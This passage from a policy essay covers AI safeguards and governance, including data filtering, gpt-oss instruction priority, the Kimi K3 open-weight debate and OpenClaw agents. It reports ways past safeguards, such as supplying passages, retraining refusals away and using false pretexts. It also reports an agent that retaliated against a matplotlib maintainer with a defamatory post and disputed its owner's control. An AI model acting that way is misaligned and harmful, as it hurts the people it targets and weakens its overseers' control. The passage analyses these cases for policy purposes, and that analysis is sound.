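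Filtering failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the conversation. The filtered models could use the passage, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the passage can simply read it. That is true, but a novice may need help understanding it, and explaining text is one of the things language models do best. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using such passages. No combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages.

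The resistance to further training is also smaller than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands more. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. The research material they used, with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But they did not test how much material an attacker would need.

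It is uncertain how well these results apply to leading models. The largest gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, which were weak even for their size and were tested mainly on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI also filtered harmful material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount from several biology collections, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model trained on the full amount. This suggests that a mild filter achieves little. It does not refute *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the material on a subject is very different from removing it.

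Filtering training data probably works only for some kinds of danger. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can keep out precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. In other researchers' experiments, removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to adapt for harmful uses. GPT-4o's flattery was such a tendency, and OpenAI traces it to rewards, which filtering documents would not have changed.

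Cybersecurity is also difficult because its harmful skills are closely tied to useful ones. A model must be able to find software flaws to help fix them, and the requests in the Fable 5 jailbreak resembled a defender's routine work. Casper and colleagues say it remains unclear whether filtering can limit harmful skills of this kind.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens rather than the whole documents that *Deep Ignorance* removed, so a model can still learn from the rest of a page. The paper reports that filtering was ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as a leading method of unlearning, which tries to remove an ability after a model has acquired it. It also reports that the method worked with imperfect labels and did not make the model harder to align. But token filtering cannot keep a model from receiving information later, and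 *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists external tools as a limit on what training can guarantee.

### What the developer, the deployer and the modifier control

OpenAI deliberately called its document on gpt-oss a "model card". For hosted products it usually publishes a "system card", which also covers the protections around the model. It could not describe those protections for gpt-oss because other people would build the systems and make their own safety decisions. Control over the two releases is divided as follows.

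| What shapes behaviour | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | A downloaded copy of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the weights | OpenAI sets it for everyone | OpenAI sets it at release; a modifier can add to it |
| Default character and refusals | OpenAI sets them and can change them later | OpenAI sets them at release; a modifier can remove them |
| Standing instructions | OpenAI writes the system prompt; users can add preferences | The host and the deployer write them |
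| Tools and outside data | OpenAI decides what to offer | The deployer decides what to connect |
| Filters and monitoring | OpenAI runs them | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to have any |

OpenAI tried to give those who deploy gpt-oss some dependable control over it through instructions. It trained the model to give priority to instructions from whoever hosts it, then the business that builds a product on it, then the user. For example, a hospital could tell its copy never to reveal patients' names, and the model should obey even if a visitor asks it to ignore the rule.

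The gpt-oss models followed standing instructions less reliably than OpenAI's hosted models. In one test, users tried to make the model say a phrase that its instructions forbade. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78% of the time, compared with about 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that deployers might therefore find it harder to prevent jailbreaks through instructions alone, and suggested that they could train their copies to resist the attacks they encountered. A hospital could thus strengthen the safeguards in its copy, although a fraudster could also remove them.

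The hospital also takes on work that OpenAI does for ChatGPT's users. The gpt-oss models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI chose not to train that reasoning to look acceptable, because that might teach a model to hide misbehaviour. The reasoning can therefore contain false or offensive statements, and OpenAI tells deployers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users. A large company can do this easily enough, but a small clinic that installs the model because it is free may not know it needs to.

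### Is a model aligned, or a deployment?

People often call a model "aligned" as if this were a fixed property of its weights, and there is a good case for doing so. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's weights, and the model's behaviour changed for all ChatGPT users, even though they had changed nothing about how they used it. Many deployers write at most a page of instructions and leave the rest to the model's defaults. A developer can also examine the weights before anyone builds a product on them. If alignment belonged only to deployments, a developer could publish a badly trained model and blame each failure on whoever had deployed it.

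The same weekend also supports the case for focusing on deployments. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery on Sunday night by rewriting its instructions, while the faulty weights were still in place. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* likewise lacked dangerous knowledge until somebody supplied it, which required no change to their weights. The right behaviour also depends on the setting. A hospital pharmacist may need a frank answer about which doses of a drug are fatal, while a homework service for children should be much more careful with the same question. OpenAI made a milder version of this point after the rollback, saying that no single default could suit 500 million people.

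Even excellent training cannot make a model respond correctly to facts it has no access to. This limits the argument that alignment belongs to the weights because a well-trained model would adapt to each setting, as gpt-oss is supposed to do by following its deployer's instructions. The argument is strong when the instructions are honest, but a fraudster can write that he trains bank staff to recognise scams and needs convincing examples. A real trainer might send exactly the same words, and the model cannot independently check the claim. A host that can see the account's history and payment details has a better chance of telling the two apart.

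Modified copies make it even harder to call a model "aligned". If the fraudster trains the refusals out of gpt-oss, he changes its weights, and OpenAI could fairly say that he now has a different model and that the original is as well aligned as before. But that won't reassure anyone who receives his letters, because he made his model cheaply from OpenAI's. For an open-weight model, people need to know how it behaves as published, how much effort it takes to make it dangerous, and how dangerous it can then become. *Deep Ignorance* measured the effort, and Wallace and colleagues estimated the danger.

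It therefore seems clearest to call a deployment aligned or misaligned, and to describe the weights by their default behaviour, the knowledge they contain and how hard they are to change. The distinction makes little practical difference for a hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT, because one company controls the weights and most of the deployment and can answer for the result. It matters a great deal for open weights, where the developer, the deployer and the modifier each control a different part. On Buytaert's principle, each should answer for the part they control, though the law may divide these duties differently.

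Every original copy of gpt-oss comes with OpenAI's alignment training, but users can remove it, and those without the technical skill can download a version that someone else has altered. Refusals in an open model therefore mainly protect people who aren't trying to misuse it, such as a student who asks a careless question or a hospital that wants a well-behaved assistant. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights protects better against deliberate misuse than training the model to refuse, though on present evidence it only slows such users down.

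## A model that cannot be recalled: Kimi K3 and the US debate on a ban, 2026

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, introduced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish its weights. For the next few days K3 was available only as a hosted model, so Moonshot could have withdrawn it, as Anthropic had withdrawn Fable in June. American officials spent those days discussing how to restrict K3. On 27 July Moonshot posted the weights on Hugging Face, and after that neither the company nor any government could recall them.

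A ban could still have changed who used K3 and on what terms. Its effect would have depended largely on the model's size, because very few people own a machine that can run K3.

### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the larger gpt-oss model. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports that the model came close to the best American hosted models on many tests. On a test of command-line tasks, K3 scored 88.3, compared with 88.0 for Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 was well ahead on a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 53.3 to K3's 43.5.

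Moonshot ran many of these tests itself, and some of the comparisons favor K3. K3 beat Fable by 42 to 35 on long programming jobs, but a fallback model handled 35% of Fable's tasks. K3 still placed near the top of independent rankings. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that it came fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and first on a ranking of web-development skill. K3's model card gives no results from dangerous-capability tests like the ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

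Anyone can download K3, but the licence restricts large hosts. Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million over any 12 months. Moonshot therefore kept some legal control over the largest hosts, but would have to enforce it in court.

### The hardware K3 needs

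Moonshot stores most of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters as 4-bit numbers, which take half a byte each, so the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes. To run at a useful speed, the whole model has to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least ten of them.

The real number is a little higher. Willison says the download is 1.56 terabytes, probably because the 4-bit format also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model use higher precision. That takes 12 accelerators, not counting the memory needed for conversations. Servers of this type usually hold eight, so an owner would need two.

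Moonshot divided K3 into 896 components called experts. The model activates only 16 of them for each token, so it uses only 104 billion parameters at a time. This saves computing time but not storage, because the next token may need different experts.

Someone could keep the weights on an ordinary drive and load each part as needed. Each token uses 104 billion parameters, which take up 52 gigabytes at half a byte each. A fast consumer drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each token would take more than seven seconds and a 1,000-token answer about two hours. Keeping the most frequently used parts in memory would help, but K3 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, which adds many tokens. A determined person could ask K3 a few questions this way, but a fraudster could not produce thousands of letters.

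Nearly everyone who wants K3 will therefore pay a host to run it. On the day the weights came out, seven hosts offered K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A host can see requests, check accounts, add filters and cut customers off, much as Anthropic can with Fable. Anyone can copy K3's weights, but most people who copy them cannot do much with them.

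This argument gets weaker as models get smaller. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a good laptop, so its users need no host. Abilities also tend to move from large models into small ones, partly through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. If K3's most worrying abilities reach a model that fits on a laptop, regulating hosts will no longer control those abilities.

Hosts also have little commercial reason to watch their customers closely. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer a published model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A host that spends money on monitoring has to charge more than one that doesn't. A law that required the same checks of every host would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country.

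### What Washington considered

US officials had considered restricting Chinese models before K3. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, says the Commerce Department drafted rules in the summer of 2025 to keep Chinese open models out of American supply chains. Advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the rules. K3 and White House personnel changes gave supporters of restrictions another chance.

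| Measure | Who would have to obey | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Listing or sanctioning Chinese laboratories | American companies that deal with them | People who already have the weights and need nothing more from the laboratory |
| Procurement bans | Federal agencies and their contractors | Everyone else |
| Security warnings | Nobody, although banks and other regulated firms would probably take notice | Anyone willing to accept the risk |
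| Security duties and liability for hosts | American companies that serve Chinese models | Foreign hosts and people who run their own copies |

The first measure in the table, adding Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List, is poorly suited to published weights. The list normally restricts what Americans supply to a foreign company, and K3's users can get the weights without supplying Moonshot with anything. SiliconANGLE nevertheless reported that a listing would in effect have barred American companies from using the laboratories' models without a licence. Sanctions would probably have more effect on large American companies that host K3, because its licence requires them to make an agreement with Moonshot, and the government could forbid such agreements.

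American export law has not covered published weights. *The open weight paradox* describes a rule from January 2025 that would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that by supporting open weights, China is deliberately exploiting the lack of any American legal tool for regulating them.

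In the week before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and the White House accused the company of getting round chip controls and of distilling Anthropic's best model. The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) also reports that 179 start-ups wrote to the administration on 22 July, warning that a ban would be a "tax on intelligence". David Sacks, who had defended the June order against Anthropic, sided with the start-ups this time and wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop".

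By early August the administration had backed away from at least one form of control. On 4 August officials told American developers that the government's new safety framework would not require testing of Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that week that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

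The exemption mattered less than it seems to, because the testing programme was voluntary and Moonshot could have ignored it. Government researchers can also download K3 and test it without anyone's permission. But testing a model after publication can lead only to a warning or a restriction on its use, because the developer can no longer withhold it. Cairncross was probably right that rules written around particular models would soon be out of date, but a rule requiring hosts to know their customers would also apply to later models.

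### The industry letter and its signatories

On 24 July, three days before Moonshot published the weights, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter against restricting open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). It eventually had more than 200 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Google joined a few days late, after people had noticed their absence. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) identified Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

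The signatories conceded that nobody controls weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that open models are worth this risk because these models let a start-up or a university build on advanced AI without training it, and let customers keep their data and change suppliers. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and the June shutdown supports that argument.

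A hospital can keep using its copy of K3 for as long as it has the hardware, but it still depends on Moonshot or another developer for a better model.

Their other main argument was that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked earlier that month, says open models can outperform commercial ones at cyber defence. One reason may be that someone studying an attack has to show a model malicious code, which the safeguards on hosted models often block. In Moonshot's own programming test, which includes some cybersecurity tasks, Fable used its fallback model on 13 of 80 tasks and refused one, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10. A defender who runs an open model can switch off such safeguards, although an attacker can do the same.

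Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a company post on 27 July. He denied ever wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". But he doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

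Amodei has the stronger argument on biology. A capable model can make a large difference to software defenders because companies can send a repair to millions of machines within days, but giving the same model to a hospital does not produce a vaccine. The signatories wrote about cybersecurity and did not address biology. Their case is much stronger for the cumulative harm of ordinary cybercrime than for a single catastrophic attack.

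Almost everyone in this dispute stood to make or lose money. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model and does better with many small builders than with a few large laboratories. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. The start-ups wanted cheap models. Sacks's side of the argument also suited an administration that preferred not to regulate.

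OpenAI's position was the least consistent. It had signed the letter, but The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models. Both companies compete with those models, and both were preparing to go public.

Amodei's proposals also suit Anthropic. He wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Hindustan Times objects that these measures favour companies that already own computing power. Masnick's headline says Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". That is an unfair description of the testing proposal, which would cover Anthropic's own models and exempt less capable ones. It is fairer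 about distillation, since Anthropic wants the government to stop competitors from cheaply training their models on Claude's outputs.

### What a ban could reach

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. For a model of K3's size, the obvious chokepoints are the advanced chips that train and run it and the companies that host it.

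Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using open models would not prevent misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is a good argument against a ban on use, but a weaker one against duties on hosts. An attacker without a dozen accelerators has to get K3 from a host, which may well be a legitimate American business. That host could notice a customer who spends all day looking for weaknesses in hospital networks, and a rule about which models ordinary companies may use would not help it do so.

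Such a rule can also go too far. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would create just enough regulatory risk to make regulated companies avoid Chinese models. He added that the government probably should not scare the largest cloud companies out of serving these models, because start-ups would then go to "sketchier providers". His employer would benefit if regulated companies went back to American models, but his warning is sound, because if Amazon and Microsoft stop offering K3, the fraudster's requests will go to a company that keeps no records and ignores the police.

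It therefore makes more sense to require hosts to identify large customers, look for serious misuse and respond to lawful requests than to make them liable for everything a model does. These requirements would leave two substantial gaps. Someone can rent a dozen accelerators and install K3 on them, and the company that owns the accelerators may know only that the customer is using a lot of computing power. Customers can also buy access from a foreign host, including Moonshot. An American law could forbid American customers to pay such a host, but it would not cover customers in other countries.

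A ban's scope would also be difficult to define. Cursor, an American programming service, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lawmakers banning Chinese models would have to decide whether Composer 2 counted as one, and how much further training would make a Chinese model American. A duty on hosts could avoid these questions by applying to any sufficiently capable model, whatever its origin.

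### How far behind open models are

Restrictions on hosted models can keep a new ability away from most people only until an open model has it too. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the overall lag is about six months and has been roughly steady for several years.

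The Decoder reported that K3 trailed leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests. K3 could still have been only a few months behind, because the hosted models were improving so quickly that scores could change a lot in that time.

Such a lag can give defenders time to repair software, as the earlier Mythos model shows. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations in April 2026. If open models followed four to seven months later, one with similar skill at finding software flaws would appear between August and November. The selected organisations could use Mythos to find flaws in important software and repair them before anyone with enough hardware could search for those they had missed.

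How much defenders gain from the lag depends on how quickly they use it. A web browser can update itself within days, while a hospital may run a scanner on old software for a decade. The lag gives defenders a head start on each new ability, but not permanent control over it. A defence against a pandemic weapon might take years, so six months would help very little.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the lag would also limit the danger of an open model trying to seize power, because the leading closed models would be more capable. The argument depends on developers having aligned those closed models, which Astral Codex Ten says nobody yet knows how to do.

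The six-month lag could change. Amodei thinks distillation shortens it and chip controls lengthen it. It also depends on whether Chinese companies continue to publish their best models, which is a commercial and political choice.

### The November report and the bills

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their 12 recommendations included banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. None of the recommendations described in the press would have barred private companies in general from using such models.

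The committees had trouble finding out how many Americans use Chinese models. The main available figure, from *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), is that open-weight models received 60% of the tokens American customers sent through OpenRouter in August, and most of those models were Chinese. The committees warned that such data could drastically understate the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter has no record of companies that run models on their own machines. If a company moved its customer support from a host on OpenRouter to its own servers, OpenRouter's open-weight share would fall even though the company's use of AI had not changed.

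The figure could also overstate open models' share of American AI use. Many customers of OpenAI and Anthropic buy directly from those companies, so their requests do not appear in it either. Counting tokens also gives a lot of weight to cheap models that people use for bulk work. Sixty per cent is therefore not a reliable estimate of that share, and nobody seems to have one. For a law on hosts, the most important missing number is the share of use that goes through no host.

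The committees' case studies are more informative. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models in customer support, DoorDash uses several Chinese models, and Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. All three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, although the committees did not calculate what it costs a company to run a model itself.

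Uren found the committees vague about the dangers. They warned that ordinary security checks might miss problems in Chinese models, but he thought this was probably true of every AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks that model files have not changed, and uses several overlapping safeguards. The Manhattan Institute is more specific. It cites independent tests which found that Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones and that several wrote less secure code for some users than for others.

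Official disapproval may already be changing what companies do. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk", though no law required it to. But SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, had its own reason to want the change, because it develops the competing Grok models. The administration was also considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, a plan that Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models* describes as a "name and shame" campaign.

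Pressure of this kind works on companies that care about their reputation, such as Airbnb. It can help make the American economy less dependent on China, but it does little to prevent cyberattacks, because those companies were unlikely to carry them out. Politicians often gave both reasons for restricting Chinese models, although a measure that serves one can be nearly useless for the other.

Members of both parties in Congress had already introduced a bill in June 2025 to keep Chinese AI out of the federal government, the No Adversarial AI Act, according to The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025). The bill had apparently not become law, since the committees were still recommending such a ban. By then the government had barred only DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems, under an order that became public in October.

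The broader FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would create federal safety duties for large developers and an emergency power to shut models down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes an early objection that the bill would leave open models alone for now but let a regulator change the thresholds later. He replies that no law can both guarantee everyone the right to publish any model and deal with catastrophic risks. That seems correct for models that could let a single actor cause severe harm. It doesn't follow that Congress should restrict the models people can download today. The thresholds matter because they determine when the restriction begins. Each bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

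Other proposals would apply before a developer publishes a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests tiers of release tied to safety, rather than a simple choice between open and closed models. The Manhattan Institute would let American laboratories cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they regularly published capable models that had passed independent tests. Those models would also give companies like Airbnb an American alternative, which a ban would not. But neither plan would bind Moonshot. Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

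### Beijing's own controls

Only China's government can order Moonshot to keep its weights private, and by July it was considering similar restrictions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release.

On 16 October Beijing published draft export controls. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that has at least two trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or is in the top ten of a major ranking. The draft would ban exports of some systems, including those that are very good at writing malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying themselves. A ministry spokesperson gave reasons similar to those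 an American official might give, including the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure.

The draft may be milder than it sounds. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports of open-source AI could qualify for automatic licences. Colville thinks it is still unclear whether this will amount to extra paperwork or real control. In the meantime, companies must register any export of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets this requirement as a way for Beijing to collect information before deciding what to license.

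CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open models. If that happens, a business that chose K3 to be independent of Washington would need Beijing's permission to get the next version. The change would also let a government stop a model of this size before its weights are public, which American law cannot do. K3's own weights are already public, and the draft does not cover technology in the public domain.

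## Agents that users run themselves: OpenClaw and Moltbook, 2026

OpenClaw is free software for running an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks, on a machine its owner controls. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which waits for someone to write to it, an OpenClaw agent runs in the background all day and wakes at regular intervals to look for work. According to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, it can read files, browse the web, send email and run commands while its owner sleeps. The argument about Kimi K3 was mostly about who held the model's weights, but an OpenClaw owner often doesn't hold the weights and still controls nearly everything else about the agent.

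### What the owner sets up

OpenClaw does not include a model. As Mondaq's *OpenClaw* explains, owners install the software on their own computers, link it to a company's model such as ChatGPT, and send it instructions through a messaging app. The agent may need access to their email, credit card numbers and passwords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, owners can instead connect the agent to a model on the same computer and run it entirely offline.

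The agent's character and memory are stored in ordinary text files, which it reads at the start of each session. Both the owner and the agent can edit these files. Someone who switches from Claude to a GPT model keeps the same files, accounts and tasks. One agent can therefore use several models in turn, and a developer that improves its model may change only part of what such an agent does.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. He had spent 13 years building a PDF software company, and the prototype took him an hour, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger*. By 2 March 2026 the project had 47,700 forks, or separate copies of its code, on GitHub. Steinberger had by then joined OpenAI and announced that an independent foundation would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0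 on 30 August. It was easier to install but still did not turn on the sandbox, a walled-off environment for running untrusted code, by default.

Owners themselves suffered much of the early damage. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* (2026) describes people whose agents gave personal or company data to strangers, and others who ran up large bills by leaving agents on. A consultant in Shanghai asked QClaw, Tencent's version, to sort his files into two folders, and it permanently erased dozens of documents. He said he would never let AI touch his work computer again. Owners have much more reason to stop an agent that harms them than one that harms somebody else.

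### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, on 28 January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw. Within days, Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents. Some appeared to be founding a religion or asking for independence, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. If these really were 1.5 million independent agents, Moltbook would strongly support the claim that there are too many AIs to govern.

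On 31 January, the cloud security firm Wiz found an unprotected database belonging to Moltbook. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, with an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple script, and Moltbook had no way to check whether an AI or a person had written a post. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

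Probably few owners had close to the average number of agents. A few people with scripts could have registered most of the accounts, while a typical owner registered one or two. Many of the accounts may never have posted. The gap persisted in June, when Moltbook claimed about 2.9 million registered agents but described only about 207,000 as human-verified.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how closely owners directed their agents, which a count of owners does not show. An agent working from a timer posts more regularly than one that waits for a person to prompt it. By this measure, the share of autonomous accounts was 9.2% at the height of activity before Moltbook shut down for repairs, and 47.9% in the burst after it restarted. The posts that seemed to show AIs becoming conscious came from accounts with clear signs of human involvement. The autonomous agents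 did not form much of a society, since when one commented on another's post, the other almost never reciprocated.

Regular timing shows that an owner was not prompting each post, but the owner may still have decided what the posts would be about. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that the configuration files set an agent's beliefs, topics and rules for posting, although some owners give their agents a lot of freedom. It also describes people who got round Moltbook's checks to run spam campaigns. The interviews in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) also describe owners who chose the material, general direction and limits but left individual posts to the agent. One owner's agent said, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine", though the owner's set-up shaped that answer too.

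A regulator dealing with Moltbook would therefore have had to deal with about 17,000 people and one company. The company could lock every agent out of the site, as it did when it repaired the database and reset their login tokens, the codes that prove which account is acting. Owners then had to notice the outage and log their agents back in. But the agents could still work everywhere else. By contrast, when OpenAI's own agents acted together in July, a single company could stop them.

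### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his first account of his encounter with an AI agent in February. Matplotlib's volunteers were struggling to handle the amount of poor code coming from AI agents, so they required that a human who understood each change take part in submitting it. When an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change, Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

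The agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, accusing him of gatekeeping. It then linked to the post in the discussion and wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (Willison, 2026). It later published an apology but left the original post online.

Nobody knew who owned the agent. Shambaugh's post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog, The Shamblog, used GitHub's records to show that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person could have kept up that pace only with a machine doing most of the work, but the records do not rule out that a person sent one message telling the agent to retaliate.

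The owner came forward anonymously about a week later. In a further post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh quotes the owner calling the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could fix scientific software. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Most of the owner's messages to the agent were five to ten words long, and when it reported a comment, the owner usually told it to answer without asking. After the attack drew complaints, the owner told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days.

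The agent's character file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole". Nothing in the file suggested attacking anyone. The owner did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to revise its own description, so the agent may have written some of them.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that its owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an AI wrote it. His estimates depend partly on an anonymous account that nobody has verified. He argues that the answer matters less than people think, because harassment that is easy to order is as worrying as an agent that attacks people unprompted. That seems right about the danger, but the answer would matter more to a court, since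 someone who orders a defamatory article is usually more to blame than someone who carelessly lets a program publish one.

### Who could have stepped in

| Party | What it controls | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Goals, permissions, accounts and the machine | Read posts before publication, or shut the agent down |
| OpenClaw project | Default files and settings | Offer safer defaults, but not stop a copy already running |
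| Model companies | Their models' training and access to them | Train models to refuse such work, or close the owner's account |
| GitHub | The agent's account and the site that carried its blog | Remove the post, suspend the account, or give records to a court |

The owner had by far the most control and could turn the program off. The agent disputed this in a comment, asking what an operator could do beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh asked the owner to turn it off, and the account soon stopped posting.

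The model companies were in a weaker position than Anthropic was with Fable. The owner switched between models from several companies, so none of them could see everything the agent was doing. The pattern of research, publication and retaliation was clear only to someone watching GitHub. Any of the companies could have refused further service, but the owner could have moved to another.

Shambaugh points out that running the model on the owner's own machine would remove even this partial control. A model much smaller than Kimi K3 could probably write an insulting article. GitHub could still have removed the post, because the agent had to publish it where other people could see it. An owner who also ran the website would have avoided that control too.

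Shambaugh had no named person from whom to seek damages. An American court might have let him sue an unknown defendant and demand records from GitHub or the model companies, but that takes money and time, and the records might have led only to a false name. He found some clues to the owner's location and kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

In a second incident, which went very differently, a reporter at the news site Ars Technica used AI while covering the story and published invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. The site admitted the error and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh thought this was how accountability should work, and it worked because everyone knew whose reputation was at stake.

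### Identifying and registering agents

Shambaugh wants rules that let people trace an agent to its owner, make the owner liable, and oblige platforms to enforce both. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026), of Johns Hopkins University, describes how tracing might work. She draws on company law, under which a customer can sue a company without tracking down its shareholders because the company has registered an address where it will accept legal papers. She proposes that the law require similar registration for autonomous agents, so that a public record links each one to a person or business that can answer for it.

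She would also require anyone who deals with an agent to check its registration, as employers must check that a new worker may legally work. If an agent broke the rules, the authorities could revoke its registration, and law-abiding businesses would stop dealing with it. A trading agent would then lose most of its economic value, and no one would have to find the machine it runs on.

Hadfield designed this mainly for buying, selling and signing contracts, and it should work best there because sellers want to know who will pay. But MJ Rathbun was giving away code and publishing opinions. For agents like that, the sites where they hold accounts would have to do the checking, which is why Shambaugh's third demand, duties on platforms, matters so much. GitHub could ask for the name of anyone who opens an account for an agent, and keep it confidential unless a court ordered its release.

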